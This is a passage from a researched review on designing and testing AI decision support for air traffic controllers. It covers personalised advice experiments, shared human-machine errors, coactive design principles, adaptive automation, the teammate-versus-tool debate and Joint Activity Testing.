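How consistent the controllers were depended on what the researchers compared. Eleven of the 14 made the same choice at least three times out of four about whether the first aircraft they turned should pass behind the other one or in front of it. But only six consistently chose the same aircraft, and only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Westin concludes that controllers are consistent in their general approach but not in the details.

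The evidence of consistency is thin even for the general approach. Someone who chose between "behind" and "in front" by tossing a coin would have a 62.5% chance of making the same choice at least three times out of four, so about nine of 14 coin-tossers would have counted as consistent. All five experienced controllers passed this test, which is mildly encouraging.

The controllers' descriptions of their own preferences did not help much either. Seven of the 14 consistently sent one particular aircraft behind the other. When the researchers later asked how they preferred to solve the conflict, nobody described that arrangement, and four described the reverse.

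To test for bias against machines, the researchers told the five experienced controllers in one session that the advice came from a controller, and in another that it came from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so acceptance rates could not show an effect of either source or conformance. Two participants said they had accepted advice they did not agree with. On average, the group rated the advice presented as human slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same.

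The nine trainees tested the display by viewing advice on two versions of a diagram of safe headings and speeds. The richer version showed the whole range of speeds at once. The trainees found it easier to understand, but accepted advice equally often with both versions. They accepted 14 of the 18 advisories that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that did not. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), which covers only the trainees' experiment, reports no significant effect of conformance. The difference of two advisories is too small to confirm or contradict the first experiment.

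The display may still matter because advice based on what a controller did with an old screen may not match what she would do with a new one. The trainees' recorded solutions came from sessions with the plainer diagram, and Westin suggests that the richer one showed them options they had not thought of.

Inconsistency seems the most plausible of the three explanations, partly because the experiments were so unlikely to detect an effect from the other two. If the details of a controller's solutions vary from day to day, an advisory that copies the details of one past solution will sometimes differ from what the controller would do now.

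### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later European project, MAHALO, used models to generate the advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reported the results in 2022. The researchers excluded two of the 34 controllers because their data were faulty. The remaining 18 in Italy had about 21 years of experience on average and the 14 in Sweden about 17, compared with two and a half years in MUFASA.

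The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled the routine traffic and proposed a heading change for each conflict. They saw three kinds of advice.

- Personal advice followed the pattern of the controller's own earlier solutions.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
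- Optimised advice came from a program that learned to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, without using controllers' solutions.

Each kind of advice appeared at three levels of transparency, meaning how much the display revealed about the reasons for it. The simplest display showed only the proposed heading. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the fullest also had a written explanation that included the intended separation. Every controller worked through two scenarios nine times, once for each combination of advice and display. They could accept the advice, alter the heading or change the altitude instead, and in Sweden they could also reject the advice.

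The table shows how much the controllers agreed with the advice and by how many nautical miles they changed the separation the advice would have produced.

| Scenario | Agreement with the advice | Average change to the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Italy A | Optimised higher than personal and group | Personal 1.62, group 1.52, optimised 0.54 |
| Italy B | No overall difference | No significant difference |
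| Sweden A | Personal and optimised higher than group | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden B | Personal and group higher than optimised | Largest for optimised |

Personal advice did well in both Swedish scenarios, and in one of them controllers also responded to it faster than to group advice. But none of the four scenarios showed significantly more agreement with personal advice than with both alternatives. In the first Italian scenario, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own way of solving the conflict than the personal advice was.

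The contrast between the countries is probably weak evidence of a difference between Italian and Swedish controllers, because the optimised advice was not the same. In Italy, it came 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed to keep the aircraft 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden, the program chose from different options, and its advice came more than a minute later and aimed for about 10.5 miles, over twice the usual minimum. Swedish controllers may have preferred personal advice partly because the optimised advice moved aircraft farther than they thought necessary.

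The personal models were also weak. The researchers had planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions, as van Rooijen and colleagues had done with students and university staff, but they had too little data for the networks to learn reliably. They built the models by hand instead, from patterns in each controller's six solutions to a scenario. A few controllers solved a conflict almost identically all six times, but most varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how far apart they kept the two, so there was often no clear pattern to copy.

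For some controllers, the personal advice was also similar to the group or optimised advice, which made the comparison less clear. Every advisory turned only one aircraft. The European Commission's project summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, notes that this did not suit controllers who preferred to turn both aircraft slightly. MAHALO is therefore a poor test of what a good personal model could achieve, though it is good evidence that such a model is hard to build from the amount of data working controllers could realistically provide.

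### More information and preferred margins

Transparency had no significant main effect, but in the second Italian scenario its effect depended on the kind of advice. As the display revealed more, agreement with the group advice rose, while agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell. Westin and colleagues think the extra information helped controllers see how much separation the advice was meant to achieve and compare it with what they would have chosen. If so, the displays may have been useful even when they lowered acceptance, because a controller who understands advice better may find a good reason to change it.

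The researchers split the controllers at each site into those whose usual separation was close to the optimised advice and those whose usual separation was farther from it. The closer group generally responded more favourably, but the analysis was exploratory. With seven measures, two scenarios in each country and three displays, there were up to 84 comparisons, and about four would be significant by chance. The researchers found 11 significant differences, one of them in the opposite direction. Preferred separation is a promising candidate for personalisation, but a new experiment is needed to confirm these results.

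The project's documents differ on what it found. The paper concludes that the study "has demonstrated that personalization helps" to make advice more acceptable. According to CORDIS, personalisation affected controllers' responses "but not in a uniform direction", which fits the results better. Together, the experiments suggest that controllers respond to how closely advice fits their preferences, but a model labelled "personal" does not always provide the closest fit.

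### Acceptance and safety

None of these experiments tested whether controllers would catch bad advice. In MUFASA and its follow-up, the researchers told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, so that doubts about safety wouldn't affect the comparison. No planned conflict ended with the aircraft too close together, but the same would have been true if a controller had accepted every advisory without looking at it.

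MAHALO measured acceptance, agreement, perceived similarity, understanding, workload, response time and changes to the separation. It had no condition in which the advice was deliberately wrong. Controllers benefit from good advice only if they accept it, but a greater tendency to accept advice is dangerous when the advice is bad.

The faster responses in MUFASA are just as ambiguous. Controllers may have responded a second faster because familiar advice is easier to judge, or because they judged it less carefully. Researchers could test which is true by repeating the Singapore experiment in which a reliable aid suddenly proposed a turn towards a third aircraft. They would give the faulty advice to some controllers in their own style and to others in a different style, then compare how often each group caught the mistake.

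Westin warns that conformance could raise trust regardless of how good the machine's decisions are, and that behaviour which looks good to the operator can conceal poor performance. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, the MAHALO team's guidelines, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) argue that personalised advice worked best with little transparency, and that controllers do not need transparency while the system is doing the right thing. Westin's warning makes this hard to accept, because a controller cannot know in advance that the system is doing the right thing and may need the extra information to find out.

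### Errors that the person and the machine share

A computer that copies a controller's strategy may also copy her mistakes, which she is then unlikely to catch. Suppose she and the computer both judge whether pairs of aircraft will come too close, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases (10% of 10%), and she could correct the computer in the 9% where only it is wrong. If the computer has learned from her and they are both wrong in 8% of cases, she could correct it in only 2%.

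| | Independent errors | Computer that copied her |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 88% |
| Only the computer wrong | 9% | 2% |
| Only the controller wrong | 9% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 8% |

The operator agrees with the computer that copies her strategy in 96% of cases and with the independent one in 82%, although the two are equally accurate. The copy would probably do better in a study of acceptance. But she could catch its mistakes in only 2% of cases, and it could catch hers in only another 2%. Even if she settled every disagreement correctly, she and the copy would both be wrong in 8% of cases, compared with 1% for her and the independent computer.

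The value of independent errors depends on how often people settle disagreements correctly. If the operator settles three-quarters of them correctly, her final decision is wrong in 5.5% of cases with the independent computer (the 1% in which both are wrong, plus a quarter of the 18% in which they disagree) and in 9% with the copy. If she does no better than a coin toss, both figures are 10%, and she gains nothing from either computer. If she does worse than that, the copy is safer because it gives her fewer disagreements to settle wrongly.

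The medical studies described earlier reported that radiologists reading knee scans settled 49% of their disagreements with the machine correctly, while orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays settled 86% correctly. A machine whose errors were independent of the reader's would have helped the orthopaedists a great deal but the radiologists only a little.

The number of mistakes a copy would share is also uncertain. The 8 points in the example are invented, and none of the conformance experiments measured how many mistakes are shared. Many human errors are slips, such as overlooking one aircraft at the end of a long shift, and a model that has learned a controller's usual pattern would not repeat them. Westin notes that models of expert judgement can be more reliable than the experts themselves because they apply the same rules every time. But the copy would share the controller's systematic errors,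 such as overestimating how fast heavy aircraft climb. Copying an expert therefore reduces independence only slightly if most of her mistakes are slips, but could reduce it a lot if most come from habit or training.

The example also involves a question with one right answer, whereas a controller choosing a turn may have several equally safe options. A machine can then choose the one she would have chosen without sharing any mistake.

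### Copying the style and checking the solution

That difference suggests a way round the problem. The machine could propose a manoeuvre in the controller's style, with her usual timing and margin, and a separate program could check it against all the traffic, not just what she tends to notice, before she sees it.

Suppose a machine that copies the operator gives wrong advice in 10% of cases, and the check stops 90% of those errors, whether or not she would have made the same mistake. Wrong advice would then reach her in 1% of cases. In the example above, the mistakes she shares with the machine would fall from 8% of cases to 0.8%. She could still accept the style of the advice as readily as before.

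Westin argues in his thesis that a conformal system should never suggest something unsafe just to match the operator. If it can predict how she would solve a conflict and evaluate that solution, it can warn her when her usual method will not work and propose another. He thinks that in such cases, advice that goes against her preferences may improve safety more than advice that matches them. Cocchioni and colleagues likewise recommend that systems look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where appropriate, and explain any advice that goes against those preferences.

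Agent Mallard, the British planning program described earlier, comes closest to this design. It uses controllers' strategies but simulates the result of each one first. Kent and colleagues explain that programs applying controllers' rules generally rely on a standard manoeuvre being safe in a familiar situation, but in complex traffic, solving one conflict can create a worse one farther along the route.

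However, Kent and colleagues had tried Mallard on only a small set of basic training scenarios, where it resolved isolated conflicts without creating new ones. Nobody had compared how controllers perform with and without it, or measured how often they catch its mistakes, so Mallard does not show that the approach works with controllers. Its strategies also represent controllers in general, so it does not test advice matched to an individual. The experiments on strategic conformance have not tested the combination of personal style and independent checking.

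The check also has to be independent of the program it checks. If the program that proposes a turn and the program that checks it use the same wind forecast, a wrong forecast could cause errors in both. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that errors in Mallard's simulation or data would carry over into its decisions. A controller who sees an aircraft drifting on the radar might notice such an error when neither program detects it, but only if she still examines advice that looks just like her own.

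Preferred separation seems the easiest preference to match, but it can affect safety as well as style, even above the legal minimum. Westin saw controllers use the diagram of safe headings to make very tight turns, which saved distance but left less room for error. A tool that learned this preference would also propose tight turns, and they would pass a check for the 5-mile minimum.

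## How should the partnership be designed?

To work safely with a computer that advises her, an air traffic controller has to be able to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it. Even if its advice matches her own style exactly, she may not know which aircraft it took into account, when it will next interrupt her, or how to make it try something else.

These requirements come from research on how people coordinate with one another. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) uses the term "joint activity" for an extended series of actions that people coordinate. It depends on an agreement, often unspoken, to work towards shared goals and to warn the others before dropping out. Participants must also be able to predict one another's actions and redirect one another as priorities shift. They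 have to maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share, which takes effort even when everyone has the same information. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues watched, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander still called one of his staff because the display could not show him whether that person had noticed it.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns these ideas into a method for designing robots and other machines that work with people. It defines three requirements, each of which applies to both the people and the machines.

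- Observability means that each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's status and what the other knows about the task and its surroundings.
- Predictability means that each partner's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on when planning.
- Directability means that each partner can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

Designers using coactive design break the job into tasks. For each task, they ask who could do it, how reliably, and how the other partner could help. Some help is necessary because one partner cannot do the task alone, and some is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable. A designer using the Fitts list would assign conflict detection to the computer. A designer using coactive design would also recognize that the controller can make the computer's predictions more reliable by telling it about a storm.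 The controller therefore needs to see that the storm is missing from the computer's data and have a way to enter it.

The table shows how a display for the two converging aircraft could fail or meet each requirement.

| The controller needs to | Poor display | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| See what the computer is doing | "Turn AEU666 right 20 degrees" appears with no reason | The same advice appears with the conflict highlighted, the other aircraft that the computer checked, and a note that it has no storm data |
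| Predict what it will do next | Advice appears at irregular times, and a second instruction for AEU666 comes as a surprise | A dotted line shows the whole detour, including where AEU666 will rejoin its route, and a timer shows when the next instruction is due |
| Redirect it | She can only accept or reject the turn, and the same advice returns after she rejects it | She can drag the heading, tell the computer to turn BAW123 instead, or keep the pair for herself |

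Johnson and colleagues warn against maximising all three, because too much information can cause as much trouble as too little. The better displays above would become unreadable if they showed this much information for every pair of aircraft in the sector.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers more detailed guidance, in the form of fourteen rules of thumb condensed from a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners and then another thirteen used drafts of the rules to evaluate real technologies, and their comments shaped the final version. This shows that practitioners can apply the rules, but not that following them in display design makes work safer. Jalaeian and colleagues say that the rules still need testing in practice.

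A model of expert strategy could add to these displays in at least five ways, none of which researchers have fully tested.

| Use of the model | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Explain advice by how it differs from the expected solution | "Turns BAW123, not AEU666, because of a third aircraft" | Only proposed |
| Flag departures from sound practice by either partner | A warning that a turn creates a new conflict | Partly tested, for the operator's departures |
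| Time help to the moment the operator needs it | Advice that arrives just before she would normally act | Partly tested, without a model of the individual |
| Let operators set their own safety margin | Advice that keeps aircraft 8 nautical miles apart instead of 6 | Only proposed |
| Choose which work to leave with people | The computer leaves her some difficult crossings in quiet periods | Only proposed |

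### Seeing what the machine is doing

Automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. Klein and colleagues describe an aircraft with ice on its wings, where the automation corrects for the uneven lift without alerting the crew. The crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation is close to its limit, and then have to take over late and unprepared. Klein and colleagues point out that the usual remedy, an alarm at a fixed threshold, tends to go off too early or too late. A display that showed the corrections growing would give the crew more warning.

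This works only for trouble that the machine has detected. Jalaeian and colleagues' last rule covers the harder case, in which the machine's model of the situation is wrong and the machine doesn't detect the error. They recommend showing the data and goals the machine is using next to other information about the situation, so that a person can spot the mismatch. If the computer's weather map is 20 minutes old, the controller might notice that it shows a storm in a different place from the live radar. She has to make this comparison herself because the computer cannot, and it takes some of her attention.

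The rules also call for two kinds of explanation. The first is general and covers what data the machine uses, how it weighs them and when it tends to fail. Operators can learn this in training. The second explains the current decision and has to be short enough to read while aircraft are converging. If the machine had a good model of what the controller expected, it could explain only how its decision differed from that, as in the example about the third aircraft.

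Explaining how advice differs from what a controller expected would help only if the model predicted her expectations correctly. Controllers in the conformance experiments were more consistent in their general approach than in which aircraft they turned, so a model might often explain a difference where the controller saw none. MAHALO's fuller displays may have helped controllers compare advice with their own preferences, but none of the displays stated how the two differed.

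The same comparison could produce warnings. The model would then have to represent sound practice and not just habit, or it would flag good solutions that are new and miss bad ones that are familiar. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues suggest a gentler version that they call mirroring, in which an AI system shows operators the patterns in their own decisions so that they can recognise their biases. A controller might learn after a shift that she leaves less room when turning heavy aircraft. This would partly make up for how little feedback she gets on the outcomes of her decisions.

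### Showing all the safe options

A display can also show the controller which actions are safe without recommending one. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes several such displays. One marks the headings and speeds that would bring the selected aircraft into conflict, like the diagram in the Swedish experiment on strategic conformance. Another marks the stretches of a planned path where a conflict would occur. A third shows the points an aircraft could detour through and still avoid the others.

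For AEU666, the heading display might show that any right turn between 15 and 40 degrees is safe, while every left turn leads towards a third aircraft. One controller could choose 18 degrees and another 30. The display therefore suits controllers with different strategies without needing a model of any of them. This is a considerable advantage, given how hard the MAHALO team found it to build personal models. The display also avoids giving a persuasive wrong answer, although it can still mislead if its data are wrong.

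Controllers at the Maastricht control centre, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, already use a display called LORD, introduced in March 2024 (TU Delft, 2024). The centre's earlier software identified possible conflicts but did not suggest solutions. LORD therefore goes further than the tools that Carvell and colleagues described, although it still does not choose a turn. TU Delft, whose research LORD is based on, says the display helps controllers decide faster and contributes to safety, but gives no measurements.

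Zou and colleagues acknowledge that these displays do not necessarily make traffic more efficient and often fail to lead people to the best solution. Existing displays mostly support simple manoeuvres, such as a detour through a single point. Their program extends the idea to longer routes.

1. From the aircraft's position, it works out which points on a grid the aircraft could reach directly without a conflict or too sharp a turn.
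2. It picks the most promising of these points and works out what the aircraft could reach from there.
3. It repeats this until it has a safe route to the exit, with up to five turning points.

The aircraft route-planning program lets people inspect the safe area at each step and the tree of routes it considered. In simulations of a Dutch sector with 20 aircraft at the same altitude, its fastest version found a safe route for 98.95% of aircraft, compared with 91.25% when it could use only one turning point. It took an average of 3.2 milliseconds per aircraft, far below the researchers' 100-millisecond limit for uninterrupted use.

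Zou and colleagues did not test the program with controllers. They note that people may not understand a program's reasoning even when it can be traced, and that only a study with operators could show whether they do. The program also assumes that aircraft fly at constant speeds and ignores uncertainty about their future positions. In this very dense traffic, it would fail to find a route for about one aircraft in a hundred, and the controller would have to solve those cases, which are probably the hardest.

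### Predicting what it will do next

Predictability matters most when the machine's behaviour changes. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that a display always show the current mode, the mode's purpose, and what would make the machine switch to another. The Asiana pilots could see that the mode was HOLD, but they were not shown its purpose or what would make it switch.

Most adaptive systems respond once the operator's workload is already high. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) tested a program that began giving advice when air traffic controllers' decisions created new conflicts. They wanted the program to step in earlier because hurried decisions often make more work. In one study they cite, about half of the solutions that controllers chose after a short-term conflict alert led to further alerts.

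The program worked in four steps.

1. After each command, it counted the pairs of aircraft that would come within 5 nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes.
2. It compared the result with four alternatives, which were to turn either aircraft left or right. If the participant's command added more conflicts than the best alternative, the program recorded a "self-complicating" decision.
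3. After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the condition, it highlighted the aircraft involved and gave advisories for the next 30 seconds.
4. The participant had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, after which the program carried it out automatically.

The advisories followed controllers' usual practice, such as turning the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one. Eighteen students and staff at TU Delft took part, none of them professional controllers, and the researchers left out two who performed much worse than the rest. Each participant handled the same 15-minute scenario under all three thresholds and once without advisories. The sector held about 11 aircraft at a time, all at the same altitude, and participants could change only the aircraft's headings.

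With the lowest threshold, the program was giving advice 24% of the time. Participants then created about eight extra conflicts each, significantly fewer than with the highest threshold or without advisories. The program working alone created three. Participants also had fewer short-term conflict alerts at this threshold than in any other condition. Overall, they accepted about 85% of the advisories. Aircraft came too close only once, after a participant rejected an advisory.

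Participants' workload ratings did not change significantly. The paper concludes that more frequent support increased frustration and reduced acceptance, but neither change was statistically significant. The participants' comments are better evidence of a problem. Many complained that the advice interfered with their own plans, and one said, "Sometimes I had another plan in my head".

Participants often put two aircraft on conflicting paths deliberately, planning to turn one again soon after. The program treated every command as final, so it counted these as mistakes. Some of the reduction in extra conflicts may therefore have come from participants giving up a workable method rather than making fewer mistakes. The reduction in alerts is more convincing because an alert came about two minutes before the aircraft would have been too close, and by then participants should usually have made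 any planned second turn.

A strategy model that represented sequences of commands might have recognised these plans. IJtsma and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with professionals, whose plans are probably more elaborate. They suggest that, unless computers get better at inferring what controllers intend, automation should help controllers take in information and leave the decisions to the controllers.

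The study tested when to offer help but used the same trigger for everyone. A model of each controller could time advice to suit when that person acts, which differed between the two controllers in Singapore. Nobody appears to have tried this.

#### The cost of adaptation

IJtsma and colleagues' program is an example of adaptive function allocation, in which the machine takes over or returns work as circumstances change. In principle, the controller gets help when she is overloaded and practices her skills the rest of the time. Johnson and colleagues, some of whom had worked on such systems for years, say that the main difficulty is deciding what to change and when, because the effects of a change on the rest of the work are hard to foresee. Klein and colleagues add that the more a system adapts to its operator, the less predictable it may become, and the more reluctant she may be to adapt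 to it. In earlier experiments that IJtsma and colleagues cite, researchers switched a task back and forth between person and machine. More frequent switching improved performance but raised workload ratings.

Pham, Ali and colleagues would accept this cost. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, they want the boundary between the controller's role and the computer's to move continually so that the more capable partner is always in control, while the controller keeps final authority. That requires a reliable way to tell which partner is more capable, which Shi and colleagues' routers lacked. The controller also cannot exercise much authority over a role change she has not noticed.

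IJtsma and colleagues suggest letting the controller decide how much help she gets. This is far more predictable, but she has to ask for help when she is busiest. A rule set in advance could keep the help predictable without requiring her to ask for it at those times. Klein and colleagues describe policies, which are explicit limits on a machine's actions that people can change while it is running. Before a shift, the controller might allow the computer to handle pairs of aircraft in level flight whenever she has more than 12 aircraft, provided it announces each change. A strategy model could help her choose the number, for instance by showing when she usually switches to simpler methods.

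### Redirecting it

A controller needs more control over a machine that acts than over one that only displays information. Jalaeian and colleagues rank technologies by assertiveness. The table applies their scale to the two converging aircraft, starting with the least assertive technology.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows nothing |
| Displaying | Shows both aircraft like all the others |
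| Highlighting | Marks the two aircraft in a different colour |
| Recommending | Suggests a turn for AEU666 |
| Interrupting | Covers part of the screen until the controller responds |
| Hard stop | Blocks her instruction to BAW123 until she has resolved the conflict |
| Takeover | Sends the turn to AEU666 itself |

Some researchers advise designing automated systems to intervene no more forcefully than necessary, because a mistaken intervention does more harm when it is forceful. They also want operators to be able to take full control at any time, and cite the 737 MAX accidents as a warning.

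This is good advice when the operator has time to use her control well, but it is too strong as a universal rule. Since the Überlingen collision, controllers have rightly had to leave an aircraft's path alone while its pilots follow a TCAS advisory. Control is also of little use if the operator cannot do the work herself. Jalaeian and colleagues recognise this, and say that people should still be able to manage a task without relying fully on the automation. In air traffic control, this would limit how much extra traffic a sector could accept with the computer's help, even though handling more traffic is one of the main reasons for introducing the computer.

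#### Setting the safety margin

Operators could also redirect a machine by changing its goals. Zou and colleagues suggest that controllers might adjust the extra separation that the program adds to the legal minimum. TU Delft reports that controllers can already customise LORD to their preferences, but does not say whether they can adjust this margin.

Zou and colleagues' simulations give some idea of how much delay a larger margin would add. They shifted the program's priorities from avoiding delay to separating aircraft, giving separation 80% of the weight. With two aircraft, this increased the average closest distance from 36 to 43 nautical miles and the average delay from 5 to 23 seconds. With 20 aircraft, the distance increased only from 39 to 41 miles, while the delay rose from 13 to 74 seconds. These distances are averages over all pairs, including many that were never close to a conflict,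 so they don't directly measure a controller's margin. Still, the results suggest that a setting that adds little delay in light traffic may add much more in heavy traffic.

A strategy model could start with the controller's usual margin and suggest a smaller one as traffic builds. Her employer would still need to set a minimum, since some controllers prefer very tight turns. A colleague who takes over the sector would also need to see the setting, or the computer's advice might surprise him.

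#### Who decides first

If the computer proposes a turn before the controller has thought of one, she can respond quickly but may not look for alternatives. Jalaeian and colleagues note that recommendations change how people solve problems, for better and for worse. If she decides first, her judgement stays independent and she gets more practice, but she may hold on to a wrong answer, as the doctors in the medical studies often did. IJtsma and colleagues suggest that late advice is also unwelcome because she has already planned her next steps around her own solution and would have to work them out again.

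Neither their experiment nor those on strategic conformance compared the two orders. Research on computer tutors, which IJtsma and colleagues also cite, has had mixed results. In one study, students performed worse with immediate feedback than when they could choose whether and when to see it. In others, delayed feedback slowed learning.

A reasonable compromise is for the controller to sketch a turn on her screen and have the computer check it before she instructs the pilot. She still chooses the solution, and if the turn would conflict with a third aircraft, she finds out before she bases further plans on it. Zou and colleagues designed their program to be fast enough for this kind of trial and error. Trial and error would take too long in the last seconds before a collision, when only a rule agreed in advance about who has authority is quick enough.

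#### Work worth leaving to people

Designers usually give a task to whichever partner does it better. Mussi and colleagues argue that the tasks left to people should also form a meaningful role whose purpose the operator understands. They observe that current decision-support systems often increase monotonous monitoring instead.

A strategy model could help by identifying which decisions depend on skilled judgement and how recently each controller has made them. If a controller has gone two weeks without handling a climbing aircraft blocked by crossing traffic, the computer could leave the next one to her, provided the sector is quiet and the computer checks her solution. This might keep her in practice with few drawbacks. But it would mean withholding advice on live traffic for training, and some employers may prefer to use a simulator. So far this is only an idea, and nobody knows how much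 practice would be enough.

### Teammate or tool?

Many researchers call machines that meet these requirements teammates, but others think the word misleads designers. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to the 1960s computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider, whose ideas led towards autonomous partners, and Douglas Engelbart, who wanted systems that extend human abilities under human control.

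Shively, Lachter and colleagues use the history of aviation to argue for automated teammates in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. By the 1970s, mechanical failures had become rarer and most new accidents involved mistakes by crews. One airliner ran out of fuel, and another crashed while a faulty landing-gear indicator distracted its crew. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate, monitor one another and share the workload. In one routine, a pilot states what she is about to do, a colleague confirms that it is right, and both watch the result.

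Shively and colleagues argue that automation can now suggest actions and monitor both the operator and the surroundings, so it "can and should be treated as a teammate". A computer could take either part in that routine, announcing its own turn for AEU666 or checking the controller's. Johnson and colleagues also favour designing automation as a teammate, because designers who aim only to make it independent tend to overlook the optional help that people and machines could give each other.

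Critics of the teammate metaphor want powerful tools under clear human command. Shneiderman (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, calls the familiar image of a human and robot shaking hands archaic and misguided, and wants people to steer AI instead of accepting control by autonomous systems. According to SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, he presents the argument that the metaphor encourages designers to imitate human abilities when they should exploit what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases and using superhuman sensors. In slides for the National Academies, he cites a surgical robot whose website states that the surgeon, not the robot, performs the operation. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*, thinks calling AI a partner wrongly treats it as human.

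Some critics also argue that machines lack the self-awareness and understanding of others that teamwork needs. According to HFES's *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group*, supporters reply that search-and-rescue dogs also lack human abilities but still work in teams with people. Klein and colleagues took a middle position in 2004, suggesting that machines might eventually join a team the way a novice or a young child can. Today's language models can discuss goals and plans much better than any system could then. But *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) warns of a "fluency trap", in which trust rises but decisions don't improve.

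The label given to an AI system has some effect on how people respond to it. *What's in a Name?* (2026) combined a survey of 751 employees who used AI with two experiments based on written scenarios. People attributed more of a mind to AI in the role of a teammate, and this was associated with greater acceptance. Once the researchers accounted for this, however, presenting AI as a teammate lowered acceptance on some measures. They suggest "support" as a safer term for today's systems. The studies measured attitudes, so they cannot show whether the label makes people work more safely.

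Much of the dispute over whether automation should be a teammate or a tool is about the word "teammate". A good tool also has to be visible, predictable and controllable, and crew resource management still puts one person in charge. Designers can have the operator and the computer monitor each other, as human crews do, without giving the computer a human voice or treating it as responsible for the outcome.

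The two approaches differ more over what the machine should do when the operator seems to be making a mistake. In a good crew, according to Shively and colleagues, anyone with important information keeps trying until the message gets through. A tool under clear command would interrupt only within limits set by the operator or her employer. If the controller is turning AEU666 towards a third aircraft, a persistent warning is worth the interruption, but if her turn only adds two miles to the route, the computer should probably not interrupt.

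## How are such partnerships tested and regulated?

Good design does not guarantee that a controller will catch the computer's mistakes, so the two have to be tested together. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe that testing has focused on how well the technology performs rather than on how it fits in with operators, even though that fit may change its performance.

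Suppose a controller working alone correctly judges 90% of aircraft pairs, both among those a conflict-detection tool would judge correctly and among those it would get wrong. With the tool, she is right on 98% of the pairs it judges correctly but only 40% of those it gets wrong. Her overall accuracy with the tool therefore depends on how often it is wrong.

| Pairs the tool gets wrong | Tool alone | Controller alone | Controller with the tool |
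|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

She does better with the tool in ordinary weather, when it gets one pair in 20 wrong, but she would do better without it during a week of storms, when it gets one in five wrong. She would do equally well with or without it if it were wrong about 14% of the time. Testing the tool alone could not reveal this, because it would not measure her accuracy with the tool, which is 98% when the tool is right and 40% when it is wrong. Testing her and the tool together only on cases that the tool gets right would measure just the 98%.

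These numbers are invented, but Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in real raters. With an AI model's help, the raters became much less accurate on the items the model got wrong, while their overall accuracy hardly changed.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends that clinical studies compare physicians who have AI support with physicians working alone, and establish under what conditions the support helps. It argues that studies comparing AI with physicians reveal little about its use in practice. Those studies are still needed to find out whether physicians with AI support do better than the AI alone. Tests of people and AI working together in practice remain rare in some fields. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI agents in nursing, found 13 reports that met its criteria, and only two of them evaluated nurses and AI working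 together in live care.

### Joint Activity Testing

Researchers at Ohio State University have developed a procedure for such tests since 2020, called Joint Activity Testing. It has four main steps.

1. The testers choose a range of difficult cases, including some on which the AI does well, some on which it is mediocre and some on which it is badly wrong.
2. Operators work through the cases with the AI and without it. If the AI has several possible displays, they try each one.
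3. The testers plot the performance of person and machine together against the difficulty of the cases.
4. They examine where performance falls and how steeply, instead of averaging it into one score.

Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* uses the word "brittleness" for a collapse in performance as cases get harder. Its graphs cover efficiency as well as accuracy, so they can show whether a human-machine pair stays accurate only by slowing down. The university also presents the method as a way to predict performance in untested cases. That seems reasonable if those cases are harder versions of the tested ones, such as the same traffic with more aircraft. It is less convincing for a new kind of failure, which may not fit anywhere on the graphs.

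The largest test so far concerned patients in intensive care. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) summarises the study, which the same researchers published in *npj Digital Medicine*. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They performed well if they rated their concern high for patients who were heading for an emergency and low for the others.

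All participants could see the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four forms of support:

- no AI
- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the percentage and the annotations.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives rounder figures of a 50% to 60% improvement and a decline of over 100%.

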